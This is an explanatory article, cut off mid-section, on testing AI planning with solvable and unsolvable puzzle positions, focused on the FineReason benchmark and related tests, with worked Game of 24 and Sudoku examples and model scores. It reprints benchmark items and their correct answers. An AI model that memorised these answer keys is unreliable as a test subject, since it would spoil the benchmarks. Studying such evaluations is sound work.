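# Testing AI planning with solvable and unsolvable puzzle positions

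## States, moves and what it means for a position to be solvable

A solvability test measures how well an AI model plans. The tester shows the model a position from the middle of a puzzle, such as a half-filled Sudoku grid, and asks either whether the position can still lead to a solution or which single move to make next. A program has already searched the puzzle and labelled each position "solvable" or "unsolvable", so a second program can mark the answers. *FINEREASON* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) builds a benchmark of this kind (a fixed set of questions for comparing models) from Sudoku, graph colouring, logic grid puzzles and an arithmetic game called the Game of 24.

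The vocabulary comes from automated planning, a field that has studied since the 1960s how a program can find a sequence of actions leading from a given situation to a goal. The exact definitions matter because two people who disagree about what counts as a move can disagree about whether a position is solvable, and then a model can lose marks for an answer that one of them would accept.

### Planning tasks and dead ends

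*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) gives the standard definition of a planning task as a tuple ⟨S, A, γ, s₀, G⟩, where S is a set of states, A is a set of actions, γ is a transition function, s₀ is the start state and G is a set of goal states. For a state s and an action a, γ(s, a) is the state that results. The function is partial, meaning that it has no value for some pairs. The rules of a puzzle determine which pairs have a value, and a is a legal move in s exactly when γ(s, a) has one. In Sudoku, writing a second 7 in a row is illegal, but writing a 7 that breaks no rule is legal even if it makes the grid impossible to complete.

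A state is a complete description of a position. According to section *3.2 State Spaces* of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, a description is complete if it includes everything needed to predict the effects of an action and to tell whether the goal has been met. If a robot cannot move without fuel, the state must include its fuel level, but it can usually leave out the colour of the floor.

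A plan is a sequence of actions. It is executable if each action is legal when it is taken, and valid if it also ends in a goal state. A task is solvable if it has a valid plan. The same definition applies to a position partway through a puzzle, with that position treated as the start. A state is solvable if some sequence of legal moves leads from it to a goal state; otherwise it is a dead end.

The usual example of a dead end comes from Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares and cannot pull them. A box pushed into a corner stays there for good. The player can still walk around and push the other boxes, so a dead end may not look stuck, and a program that fails to notice one can waste a lot of computation. *What Matters in Hierarchical Search for Combinatorial Reasoning Problems?* (2024) shows a search that expanded two positions from a dead end, explored more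 than 300 others from there and found no solution within its budget.

Usage of "dead end" varies a little. *The FF Planning System* (2011) adds the condition that a dead end must be reachable from the start state, which is true of any position met in actual play. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more narrowly, for a Sudoku board with no legal moves left. A Sudoku can become unsolvable twenty moves before the player runs out of legal moves, and it must be labelled unsolvable from that earlier point.

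### Search trees and backtracking

A program called a solver can find out whether a state is solvable by trying the moves. The record of what it tries is a search tree. The start state is the root, each legal move leads to a child, and each child links back to its parent. Qin and colleagues draw such trees for Sudoku and for Countdown, a version of the Game of 24 with any target number. With four numbers, they count 1,152 paths from top to bottom, which is 24 first moves (six pairs times four operations) times 12 second moves times 4 last moves.

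Depth-first search follows one path down as far as it goes before trying another. When it has exhausted everything below a state, it backtracks, which means it returns to the parent and takes the next untried move. Plain backtracking always undoes the latest move. *3.5 Uninformed Search Strategies*, in the same textbook, shows that memory grows only in proportion to the length of the current path, but time can grow as bᵏ in a tree with b moves at each state and a depth of k. If moves can lead back to an earlier state, the search may never stop. This can't happen in the Game of 24 as long as moves only combine numbers, because each move shortens the list by one and the game ends after three moves.

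We can label the positions in a tree like this from the bottom up. A finished position is solvable if it is a goal. Any other position is solvable if at least one of its children is, and a dead end otherwise.

### A worked example: 14, 12, 12

In the Game of 24, the player gets four numbers and must combine them with +, −, × and ÷ to make 24, using each number exactly once. *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (2026) describes it as a planning task. An action replaces two numbers in the list with the result of combining them, and the goal is a list containing only 24.

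One of the prompts that Chen and colleagues print begins with 5, 9, 12, 12. The player has already added 5 and 9, so the current state is 14, 12, 12. Because the two 12s are interchangeable, there are ten distinct ways to combine two numbers. Six combine 14 with 12, since subtraction and division each give two results depending on the order, and four combine 12 with 12. Each leaves two numbers, a and b. The third column lists the results of combining a and b, in the order a + b, a − b, b − a, a × b, a ÷ b, b ÷ a.

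| Move | Numbers left | Possible final results | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 + 12 | 26, 12 | 38, 14, −14, 312, 13/6, 6/13 | unsolvable |
| 14 − 12 | 2, 12 | 14, −10, 10, **24**, 1/6, 6 | solvable |
| 12 − 14 | −2, 12 | 10, −14, 14, −24, −1/6, −6 | unsolvable |
| 14 × 12 | 168, 12 | 180, 156, −156, 2016, 14, 1/14 | unsolvable |
| 14 ÷ 12 | 7/6, 12 | 79/6, −65/6, 65/6, 14, 7/72, 72/7 | unsolvable |
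| 12 ÷ 14 | 6/7, 12 | 90/7, −78/7, 78/7, 72/7, 1/14, 14 | unsolvable |
| 12 + 12 | 24, 14 | 38, 10, −10, 336, 12/7, 7/12 | unsolvable |
| 12 − 12 | 0, 14 | 14, −14, 14, 0, 0, undefined | unsolvable |
| 12 × 12 | 144, 14 | 158, 130, −130, 2016, 72/7, 7/72 | unsolvable |
| 12 ÷ 12 | 1, 14 | 15, −13, 13, 14, 1/14, 14 | unsolvable |

Only (14 − 12) × 12 reaches the target of 24. The other nine first moves are legal but leave unsolvable positions. The most tempting is probably 12 + 12, which makes 24 immediately, but the 14 must still be used, and any operation with it changes the 24. Subtracting in the wrong order, 12 − 14, leads to −24 instead of 24. The state in the first row, 26 and 12, also appears in the prompt, marked as already explored and unsolvable.

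The prompt's rules also let the player undo the last operation, which here leads back to 5, 9, 12, 12, another solvable position. Undoing is an eleventh legal move, and 14 − 12 is the only good move among the ten that combine numbers. If undoing counted towards solvability, this puzzle would have no dead ends, since the player could always back out of 26 and 12 and start again. Chen and colleagues label a state by whether a solution lies below it in the tree, so undoing doesn't count.

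### Marking without people

Once the labels exist, a program called the checker can mark a next move automatically. It rejects the model's move if the rules do not allow it. Otherwise, it applies the move to the current state and looks up the label of the resulting state. The answer "2, 12" is right because it leads to a solvable state, while "24, 14" is wrong. For the yes-or-no question, the checker only compares the model's answer with the label of the position shown.

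Nobody has to write a model answer, and there is often more than one good move. In the previous position, 5, 9, 12, 12, a player can start with 5 + 9. Another good start is 12 − 9, which leaves 3, 5 and 12, and then (5 − 3) × 12. A third is 12 − 5, which leaves 7, 9 and 12, and then (9 − 7) × 12. An answer key that listed only one of these starts would mark the other two wrong, while the lookup accepts all three.

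Whole plans work the same way. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Blocksworld, a classic planning exercise about stacking blocks, where the goal is to get an orange block on top of a red one. The reference plan has four steps. OpenAI's GPT-4 produced a six-step plan that also takes the red block off a blue one and puts it on the table, which the goal did not require. The longer plan still counts as a success because every step is legal and the orange block ends up on the red one.

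The method needs many labels. A single next-move question about 14, 12, 12 requires ten, one for each state the model might move to.

### Why "unsolvable" is harder to establish

It takes less work to show that a position is solvable than to show that it is unsolvable. The calculation (14 − 12) × 12 = 24 shows that 14, 12, 12 is solvable, and anyone can check it. Showing that the other nine moves fail requires all 53 calculations in the third column outside the second row, leaving aside the division by zero, because any calculation left out might have reached 24.

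A computer can do 53 calculations almost instantly, but the number grows quickly with more starting numbers. *ChainSearch* (2026) calculates that there are 6! × 42 × 4⁵, or 30,965,760, ways to order six numbers, bracket them and choose the operators. The same formula gives 7,680 for four numbers, which is higher than the count of paths by Qin and colleagues because it counts written expressions, many of them equivalent. A solver doesn't have to try every expression. It can prove that whole groups of moves fail together, as a Sudoku player does on noticing an empty cell that no digit can fill. Anyone relying on that result must either check the proof or trust the solver.

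A certificate is a piece of evidence that a simple program can check. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (Wang and Abdulaziz, 2025) points out that a plan is its own certificate, since it can be checked by carrying out the steps, and it is usually short. A certificate that no plan exists can, in the worst case, be exponentially long in the size of the task. This is true for most planning formalisms of interest unless NP and PSPACE, two classes of problems that most theorists believe to be different, are the same. Careful design can still keep certificates short for large classes of tasks. According to *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025), planning researchers routinely check plans with validation programs, but certificates of unsolvability that cover a wide range of planning algorithms are recent.

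A "solvable" label can include a solution as proof, but an "unsolvable" label usually depends on trusting that the solver tried every legal move and did not stop early.

### What the final answer hides

Most reasoning benchmarks mark only the final answer. Chen and colleagues built theirs because those marks give little information about the steps leading to the answer. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues list cases that a success rate does not distinguish. An agent may reach the goal after an illegal action. It may fail because it broke one rule once, or because it never came near the goal. It may also spend its whole budget on a goal that no plan could have reached.

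Whether a checker can catch an illegal step depends on what the final answer contains. In the Game of 24, the finished expression records every operation, so a careful checker will spot a number used twice. Many tests of agents on websites or in software inspect only the final state, so they can miss a forbidden action taken earlier.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues measured how often models break the rules by checking every action that four models of the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 generation proposed on 50 tasks. When the models had to write a complete plan in advance, 46% to 64% of the plans for solvable tasks contained an illegal action, depending on the style of prompt, and such plans made up 89% of the failures. Two prompts can produce similar success rates but very different shares of legal plans. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite solved 25.0% of the solvable tasks with a direct prompt and 22.5% with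 a prompt to reason step by step, a difference of one task in 40, but the share of its plans that were legal from start to finish fell from 45.0% to 27.5%.

A run can also be lost long before it ends. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4, then the strongest model available, 100 fairly hard Games of 24 and had it write out three intermediate equations for each. It solved 4%. About 60% of the attempts had already failed at the first equation, with a step that was either invalid or left 24 out of reach. For example, 4, 9, 10 and 13 can make 24 as (10 − 4) × (13 − 9), but a player who opens with 4 + 9 is left with 13, 10 and 13, which cannot. Checking each move would show that this attempt failed at the first step, while marking only the final answer would show just that it failed.

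Countdown requires the same foresight. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) gives the example of making 19 from 11, 14, 40 and 97. Before writing anything, a model has to settle on the form of the whole calculation, one difference divided by another: (97 − 40) ÷ (14 − 11). Models that lack this foresight tend to go wrong in the last equation. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) checks whether each equation in such solutions is true, and reports that the last one was true 54.8% of the time for the best model in the comparison and 42.3% for the runner-up. It explains that when a model cannot plan, its failure to reach the target becomes apparent only at the last step. By then, any equation that gives the target has to be false.

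## How FineReason turns puzzles into questions with checkable answers

Chen and colleagues first gave six models whole puzzles to solve, and some of the scores were odd. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that answers fairly directly, solved 83.7% of the Games of 24, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a sister model built to reason at length before answering, solved 48.0%. On graph colouring, the reasoning model did better, solving 80.4% to the plain model's 35.3%. Sudoku scores barely differed. Five of the six models, including OpenAI's reasoning model o1, solved none, and Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 3 of 51 puzzles (5.9%).

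Chen and colleagues conclude that whole-puzzle scores alone may not be a reliable measure of reasoning. The flipped order gives this less support than it appears to, because three Sudokus are too few to rank anything. The gap in the Game of 24 is too wide to be luck, but it could have a mundane cause, such as the way one model lays out its answers, which they don't investigate. The zero scores are stronger evidence. The Sudoku in their sample prompt starts with 47 empty cells, and a model that filled each cell correctly 95% of the time, without ever going back to fix a mistake, would finish only about 9% of such grids. Questions about single positions can distinguish a very weak player from a fairly good one even when a whole-puzzle test gives almost everyone zero.

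### Four puzzles and their smallest moves

To get those positions, Chen and colleagues break each puzzle into what they call minimal moves. A player can reverse each move, so play can go forward or back.

| Puzzle | Forward move | Backward move | Puzzles used | Solvable states | Unsolvable states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | write one digit | erase one digit | 51 | 250 | 250 |
| Graph colouring | colour one vertex | remove one colour | 51 | 250 | 250 |
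| Game of 24 | combine two numbers | undo a combination | 98 | 250 | 250 |
| Logic grid puzzles | fill in what one clue gives | take out what a clue gave | 50 | 94 | 406 |

The Sudokus come from a public collection on Kaggle, a site for sharing datasets, and the Games of 24 come from the set that Yao and colleagues used for *Tree of Thoughts*. In graph colouring, the player must colour each point, or vertex, in a network so that no two joined vertices match, using no more than a fixed number of colours. Chen and colleagues generated random networks and ran a backtracking program to find the fewest colours each one needs.

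In a logic grid puzzle, the solver completes a table from written clues. One of the printed examples is a doctor's appointment list with four times, four patients, four ailments and four insurers. By its eighth clue, the patient with vertigo and the patient with Ambercare insurance are different people, one with the 11:00 appointment and the other named Billy. Applying that clue puts vertigo at 11:00 and both Billy and Ambercare at 12:00. This single "minimal" move enters three facts, whereas one in Sudoku enters a single digit.

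English clues are harder to write as a program than the rules of the first three puzzles, so Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o translate each clue into a condition on the table. They checked the translations by hand and confirmed that every known solution satisfies the resulting conditions. For example, "The patient with back pain has an appointment one hour before Guy" becomes the condition that Guy's time minus the back-pain patient's time equals 1.

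### Building and labelling the tree

A program runs a depth-first search from each starting puzzle, making one minimal move at a time until no valid states remain to explore. It then labels a state solvable if the part of the search tree below it contains at least one solution.

The search can't have tried every cell in every order. In the Sudoku with 47 empty cells, writing any selection of the missing digits in their correct places gives a solvable state, and there are 2⁴⁷ such selections, about 141 trillion. An exhaustive search is practical only if it fills the cells in a fixed order. The seven Sudoku prompts that Chen and colleagues print all appear to come from such a search, with cells filled left to right along each row and then down to the next. The printed colouring example likewise takes the vertices in numerical order. The order doesn't affect whether a state is solvable, but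 it matters for how to mark a correct digit that a model writes somewhere else in the grid.

Chen and colleagues drew 500 states per puzzle type from the finished trees, spread evenly over the depths of the tree, for a total of 2,000 for each of the two questions. They wanted half of the states to be solvable, but the logic grid trees held only 94 solvable states with an unsolvable child. States needed such a child because each prompt includes one as a recorded dead end. As a result, a model that called every grid-puzzle state unsolvable would score 81.2% on the yes-or-no question.

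### Asking whether a position is solvable

The prompt for the first question, state checking, contains the rules, the current state, one recorded dead end and two options, (A) solvable and (B) unsolvable. The printed prompts for Sudoku, graph colouring and the Game of 24 leave out earlier states, although Chen and colleagues describe the prompts as including them. Only the grid-puzzle prompt has the starting table and the clues applied so far.

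The instructions also ask the model to think step by step and not to solve the puzzle by programming. Without the request not to program, models tended to write a Sudoku solver or a colouring algorithm rather than reason about the position. The printed next-move prompts don't include that request.

In the printed Sudoku example, the top six rows are complete. The bottom three look like this, with dots for empty cells:

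```
8 7 2 | 6 9 3 | 5 4 1
3 6 . | . 5 . | . 7 2
. . . | . . 4 | 3 8 .
```

The recorded dead end is the same grid with a 1 in the first empty cell, at row 8, column 3. No rule forbids that 1. But column 3 still needs a 1 and a 4, and row 9 already has a 4, so the 4 has to go in row 8 and the 1 below it. With the 1 in row 8, no digit fits in the cell underneath. For the grid without that 1, the same kind of reasoning fills the other cells, giving 3 6 4 8 5 1 9 7 2 and 9 5 1 7 2 4 3 8 6 as the last two rows, so the right answer is "solvable".

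The colouring example is similar. It has 24 vertices, numbered from 0, and allows eight colours. The first 18 vertices are already coloured, and in the recorded dead end, vertex 18 gets colour 8. Vertex 21 is joined to vertex 18 and to vertices of all seven other colours, so no colour is left for it. A player can spot either dead end by checking one other cell or vertex. Because the sample covers all depths, other states require looking much further ahead.

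### Asking for the next move

The second question, which Chen and colleagues call state transition, asks for the state after exactly one move. For Sudoku, the prompt gives the starting puzzle, the grid two moves ago, the grid one move ago, the current grid and a recorded dead end, each with its true label. It also defines a move as filling one empty cell or erasing one filled cell. Read literally, this definition lets the player erase the digits printed in the original puzzle.

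The prompt includes the true solvability label so that the model's choice of move can be tested separately from its ability to judge whether the current state is solvable. Without the label, a model that mistook an unsolvable grid for a solvable one would write another digit and lose the mark, although continuing is sensible if the grid is solvable. Its misjudgement of the position would then count as a badly chosen move. This would happen often, since GPT-4o recognised only 6.4% of the unsolvable Sudoku states in the first question.

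The separation is complete only at unsolvable states, where the model only has to step back. At a solvable state, it must still judge the positions that its candidate moves lead to. In the Game of 24 prompt that starts from 5, 9, 12, 12, the position 14, 12, 12 is labeled solvable, but only one of the ten ways to combine two of those numbers leads to another solvable position. Finding it requires the same looking ahead as answering the yes-or-no question.

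Under the marking rule, a correct answer at a solvable state is "an unvisited child of the given state", and the correct answer at an unsolvable state is its parent. The rule doesn't say that the child must be solvable, but Chen and colleagues list moving to an unsolvable child among the errors, so they evidently mean a solvable one. Stepping back from a solvable state is also wrong under this rule, even though the parent is solvable too.

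At an unsolvable state, the required answer is the parent state, which is the grid from one move earlier. The prompt already contains this grid, so a model could copy it. However, the instructions are to make one move that makes progress towards a valid solution, with no mention that an unsolvable label calls for a step back.

In the instructions that Chen and colleagues publish with their code, the command listed for the Sudoku next-move question with the Qwen model specifies the state-checking prompt and scorer, so it runs the yes-or-no question again. Anyone who wants to rerun the test should read the commands before copying them.

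### What the six models scored

GPT-3.5 dates from 2022 and the other five models from 2024 or early 2025, so all six are now well behind the best models. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy on state checking, then on the next-move question.

| Model | Sudoku | Graph colouring | Game of 24 | Grid puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 49.0 / 10.6 | 52.2 / 20.4 | 56.4 / 14.2 | 42.6 / 11.4 |
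| GPT-4o | 52.4 / 38.8 | 56.4 / 49.4 | 82.6 / 23.0 | 52.4 / 10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 51.6 / 26.6 | 58.6 / 35.4 | 88.2 / 39.2 | 40.8 / 9.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50.4 / 39.0 | 56.8 / 45.8 | 93.4 / 54.6 | 37.4 / 18.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 69.2 / 48.8 | 92.6 / 46.4 | 96.0 / 48.6 | 89.0 / 51.4 |
| o1 | 81.0 / 70.2 | 94.6 / 65.0 | 97.4 / 86.6 | 88.8 / 77.6 |

The two reasoning models, in the bottom rows, score far higher than the others on state checking in every puzzle except the Game of 24, where Gemini 2.0 Flash comes close. On Sudoku, the four general-purpose models do about as well as random guessing. o1 solved no Sudoku from start to finish, but it judged 81.0% of the positions correctly and chose an acceptable move 70.2% of the time.

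Chen and colleagues report a 19.7-point gap between o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. This matches the gap in the Game of 24, the puzzle where the two models differ most, when scores for judging positions and choosing moves are averaged. Across all four puzzles, the average gap is 14.9 points. Most of it comes from choosing moves, where o1 leads by about 26 points, compared with less than 4 on judging positions.

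Every model in the table did better on state checking than on choosing a move, in every puzzle. In the first version of their paper, from February 2025, Chen and colleagues called this an "execution gap" and took it as a sign that models skip intermediate steps or look for a shortcut to the final answer. Some of the gap comes from the question format, because guessing earns 50% on a yes-or-no question about a state but very little when choosing a move means writing out an entire Sudoku grid.

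### Dead ends that models miss

Accuracy near 50% can come from guessing or from giving the same answer almost every time. To distinguish between the two, Chen and colleagues report recall, the share of unsolvable states that a model identified as unsolvable, and precision, the share of its "unsolvable" answers that were right.

GPT-4o identified 16 of the 250 unsolvable Sudoku grids, a recall of 6.4%. Its precision was 80%, so it must have answered "unsolvable" for only about 20 of the 500 grids, half of which were solvable. It called nearly every grid solvable rather than guessing at random. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5 behaved the same way, with recalls of 3.2% and 4.8%.

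o1 caught 73.2% of the unsolvable grids, or 183, and raised about 28 false alarms. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking caught more, 87.2%, but it also condemned roughly 120 of the 250 grids that could still be solved. Its higher recall reflects a greater readiness to answer "unsolvable", and its overall accuracy was 12 points lower than o1's.

Chen and colleagues think that the depth of the tree explains the low recall of general-purpose models. The results fit this explanation. GPT-4o identified 95.6% of the dead ends in the Game of 24, which lasts three moves, but 44.8% in graph colouring, 47.8% in grid puzzles and 6.4% in Sudoku. The models also judged Sudoku positions more accurately when fewer cells were empty. However, the four puzzles differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of depth.

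FineReason adds that such models are too optimistic about tasks beyond their ability, but also conservative, because GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 are usually right when they call a Sudoku unsolvable. The Sudoku results clearly show the optimism, but the evidence for conservatism is about 20 answers from one model and 16 from the other. In the Game of 24, GPT-4o mostly made the opposite mistake, calling solvable positions unsolvable in about 76 of its 87 errors.

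o1's mistakes were different. Chen and colleagues sorted a sample of them by hand (the percentages fit a sample of 51), and the largest group, 39.2%, came from misreading information. One puzzle asks the solver to match four films with their directors and earnings. In the current state, the director Nan Norman is at $2 million and the film *Easy to Love* is at $11 million. o1 declared this position unsolvable. It ruled out $2 million for *Amerigo* because Norman already occupied that row, but a film and a director can share a row, and in this puzzle they must. Putting *Amerigo* in Norman's row, *Tippecanoe* at $5 million and *Zephyr Breeze* at $8 million satisfies every clue.

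In other cases it followed one line of reasoning to a contradiction without trying another, invented a constraint, missed a conflict between clues, or reasoned correctly but drew the wrong conclusion.

### Five ways to get a move wrong

For the next-move question a program can sort the mistakes, because it knows where each answer lies in the tree. Chen and colleagues did this for Sudoku and found five types. Three occur at solvable states:

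- **Multiple moves:** the model fills more than one cell.
- **Invalid move:** the new digit breaks a Sudoku rule. In the printed example, o1 writes a 5 in a 3×3 box that already has one.
- **Unsolvable child:** the move is legal but leads to a dead end. GPT-3.5 wrote exactly the digit that the prompt had recorded as a dead end.

The other two occur at unsolvable states:

- **Backtracking failure:** the model doesn't return to the parent. It may play on, as GPT-3.5 does in the printed example, or jump back too far.
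- **Sibling:** the model takes back the last digit and writes a different one in the same answer, which brings it to another child of the same parent.

Failing to backtrack was the most frequent error for every model. Most models did much better at solvable states than at unsolvable ones, and Chen and colleagues suggest that this may be because language models always generate text forwards. GPT-3.5 was the exception and was weak at both. General-purpose models also often made invalid moves, so many of them were not checking the basic rules of Sudoku. For the two reasoning models, the second most frequent error was moving to a sibling state.

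Some of these errors have little to do with planning. In the printed example of multiple moves, o1 adds a 7 and a 3 to the seventh row. Both digits are correct, so the grid is still solvable, but it is one step further along than the question asked for. In the printed sibling example, the last digit written was a wrong 9, and o1 replaces it with the correct digit, 3. A person solving the puzzle in pencil would do the same and think of it as one correction, but the checker counts removing the 9 and writing the 3 as two changes. It marks both answers wrong because the rules allow only one change. Chen and colleagues attribute the sibling errors to weak instruction-following, but these errors still lower the same accuracy score as a move into a dead end.

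Comparing models is complicated because different kinds of answers can both score zero. In a related answer, o1 accepted the "unsolvable" label, identified the bad digit and found a better one. GPT-3.5 ignored the label and failed to backtrack.

### Newer models on related tests

More recent results come from benchmarks related to FineReason. Solving whole Sudokus remained hard for models for some time. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tests six models on nine puzzle types at rising levels of difficulty. Only GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking solved any Sudokus, and they solved just a few at the easiest level. Graph colouring was among the puzzles with moderate to high pass rates, as it had been for o1.

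*Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) also checks every step. It tested 51 models on 300 puzzles of 20 kinds, using a program that can examine any intermediate board and name the rule it breaks. This is a weaker test than FineReason's label, since a Sudoku board can obey every rule and still have no solution. Even so, when the models could consult the program as they worked, GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting rose from 20.2% of puzzles solved to 56.0%, and Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0.3% to 30.0%.

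Models can also learn to recognise unsolvable puzzles. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) describes training that raised a model's detection rate for unsolvable Zebra Logic puzzles from 69.0% to 87.0%. These puzzles are related to FineReason's grid puzzles. On the 8-puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a small frame, the same training raised the rate from zero to only 15.8%.

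The closest successor with current models is *LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), in which models play 114 levels of six computer puzzle games by looking at screenshots and clicking. In two of the games, a legal move can make the level unsolvable without warning, and later moves stop working. The model gets no labels or list of recorded dead ends, and has to decide alone when to give up and restart.

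OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 91.7% of the objectives, most of which are runs of several levels. It failed only on the hard tier of Bolt Unscrew, a game about moving bolts between a limited number of free holes. A human player completed every objective. Seven of the ten general-purpose models completed none above medium difficulty.

On Bolt Unscrew levels, the human reached a dead end in 52 of 69 attempts, a higher rate than the models' 173 in 439, but recovered. The models had more trouble recovering. When their moves stopped working, they usually assumed that a click had missed, not that the board was lost. Zhang and colleagues then told models that the board was lost. The models restarted, but most of them reached a dead end again, whether or not they had a record of the failed attempt.

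## What counts as a good move when the rules are clear

At a solvable position, FineReason accepts a move to any unvisited solvable child. Other benchmarks use weaker or stricter standards. The table lists five standards from weakest to strictest, and a move that meets one normally meets all the weaker ones.

| Standard | What the checker works out | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | whether the rules allow the move | accepts moves that ruin the position |
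| No broken constraint | whether the new board already breaks a rule of the puzzle | accepts mistakes that show up only later |
| Goal still reachable | whether the new position has any solution | accepts moves that get nowhere |
| Closer to the goal | the length of the shortest solution before and after | rejects harmless detours |
| Single best move | how every available move compares | works only where one move clearly wins |

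### Legal moves

Checking whether a move is legal is quick. In the usual encoding of a planning task, a state is a set of true facts, and each action has a list of required facts. A program checks that the state contains those facts, and repeats this for each action to find every legal move.

Language models do surprisingly badly at the same task. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,040 questions of eight types about 13 planning domains (a domain is a family of tasks with the same rules, such as Blocksworld). One type asks for every legal action in a given state. OpenAI's o1-preview got 44% of these right and GPT-4o got 25%. One missing or invented action makes the whole answer wrong, but even with partial credit for overlap with the correct list, o1-preview scored only 57%.

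### Broken constraints

In FineReason's Sudoku, writing a second 7 in a row is an illegal move. In Pencil Puzzle Bench, Waugh lets the model write it, as a person with a pencil could, and a program then reports the duplicate. This check is also quick, because the program looks only at the current board.

The 300 puzzles include 15 of each kind (five short, five medium and five long), and a solver confirmed that each has exactly one solution. When the models had to give all their moves in one answer, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking solved 27.3% and GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting solved 27.0%. GPT-5.2 might have done better, but 35% of its requests failed before it answered. With reasoning switched off, it solved one puzzle.

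Access to the checking program helped some models much more than others. GPT-5.2's score more than doubled, but Opus 4.6 with extended thinking went from 28.6% to 33.3% on the same 84 puzzles. Each model had only one run, so a four-puzzle gain like Opus 4.6's could be chance.

A constraint check can also report a violation too early. In Norinori, the player shades cells in pairs, so that every shaded cell touches exactly one other. The first cell of a pair has no partner until the next move, and Waugh lists "Shaded cell has no adjacent shaded cell" among the violations that the program reports on unfinished boards. A checker that rejected every move with a violation would reject the first half of every pair. To judge moves fairly, it would have to count only the violations that no later mark can repair, such as two 7s in the same row.

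The bigger weakness is making mistakes that break no rule yet, like the 1 in FineReason's printed Sudoku that leaves no digit for the cell below it. In *TopoBench*, Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues (2026) measured how much damage such mistakes do by giving DeepSeek V3.2 partly played puzzles to finish, 300 for each condition. The opening moves came from a correct solution in the normal condition and, in another, from a wrong branch cut off before any obvious violation.

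The wrong branch lowered accuracy by 20.8 percentage points in Bridges, a puzzle about linking numbered islands, and by 11.3 points in Undead, where the player places monsters so that the right number are visible along each line of sight. Maniparambil and colleagues also tested an outright rule violation at the last step, which lowered accuracy by 10.6 points in Bridges and 11.3 in Undead. The Bridges comparison isn't quite fair, because the wrong branch also takes away the model's head start, while the violation spoils only the latest move. But a constraint check would catch the violation and find nothing obviously wrong with the branch.

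Pencil Puzzle Bench could apply a stronger standard with almost no extra work, because it already stores the solutions. Each puzzle has only one solution, so any mark that contradicts it is a mistake that must be erased before the puzzle can be solved. Telling a model which marks are wrong while it works would let it find the answer by trial and error, but a checker could compare its moves with the solution afterwards to find the first wrong one.

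### Keeping the goal in reach

To apply FineReason's standard, a program has to determine whether the new position has a solution. For an ordinary Sudoku, one run of a solver is enough. For planning tasks in general, this problem is PSPACE-complete, and every known method can take exponential time in the worst case.

Kokel and colleagues test a related skill with a reachability question, which asks the model to name a fact that can never become true, whatever moves follow, or to answer "None" if every fact can. They store some of the unreachable facts, and an answer that matches one of these is correct. If the model names a different fact, the checker makes that fact the goal of a new planning task and runs a planner. The answer is wrong if a plan exists and correct otherwise. To keep the marking sound, they leave out any state where they know of no unreachable fact but can't rule one out.

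OpenAI's open-weight GPT OSS 120B scored highest at 68%, followed by o1-preview at 66%. GPT-4o scored 32%. No model scored above 13% on a harder version that asks for an action that can never become legal. Even the right answers often needed no foresight. Of o1-preview's 16 right answers, nine were "None" and four involved the impossible move of putting a block on top of itself or taking it off itself.

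### When every move can be undone

Checking whether a move keeps a puzzle solvable can't rule out moves that the player can undo. Suppose a move leads from a solvable position s to another position s′. If a further move leads back to s, then s′ is solvable too, because the player can go back and follow the solution from s. So in a puzzle where the player can undo every move, no legal move from a solvable position leads to a dead end.

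In many standard puzzles, every move can be undone, so no legal move can make a solvable position unsolvable. Examples include Blocksworld, sliding-tile puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves discs between three pegs and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. If a move counts as an error only when it makes a solvable position unsolvable, a player could slide the same tile back and forth forever in the 8-puzzle, which has a 3×3 frame with one gap, without making an error.

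FineReason avoids the problem by ignoring undo moves in its labels. Undo moves are easy to tell from forward moves in a puzzle that goes from empty to full, but the 8-puzzle has no such direction, because the reverse of a slide is another slide.

Asking whether a position is solvable still makes sense in the 8-puzzle, since exactly half of the 362,880 arrangements are, but answering doesn't require planning. It only requires reading the tiles row by row, skipping the gap, and counting the pairs in which a larger number comes before a smaller one. Sliding a tile sideways leaves this order unchanged. Sliding it up or down moves it past two other tiles, which changes the count by two or not at all, so an odd count stays odd. The solved board has a count of zero, so every board with an odd count is unsolvable. It can also be shown that every board with an even count is solvable. A model can therefore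 use the count to label every position correctly without being able to work out which tile to move.

Looping is a common way to fail. In *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on four puzzles, including a version of Blocksworld. Their GPT-2 models solved 21% to 25% of new block puzzles of the sizes they had trained on, and loops accounted for 80% to 92% of the failures. Every move in these loops is legal and every position is solvable, so neither a legality check nor a solvability label would reveal the error. The same models solved none of the larger puzzles, and over 91% of those failures were illegal moves, which any checker would catch.

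### Measuring the distance to the goal

The remedy is to ask how far away the goal is. Let h\*(s) be the number of moves in the shortest solution from s, with h\*(s) = ∞ if there is none. A position is solvable when h\*(s) is finite, so a solvability label records only one thing about this number. A move from s to s′ brings the goal closer when

h\*(s′) = h\*(s) − 1.

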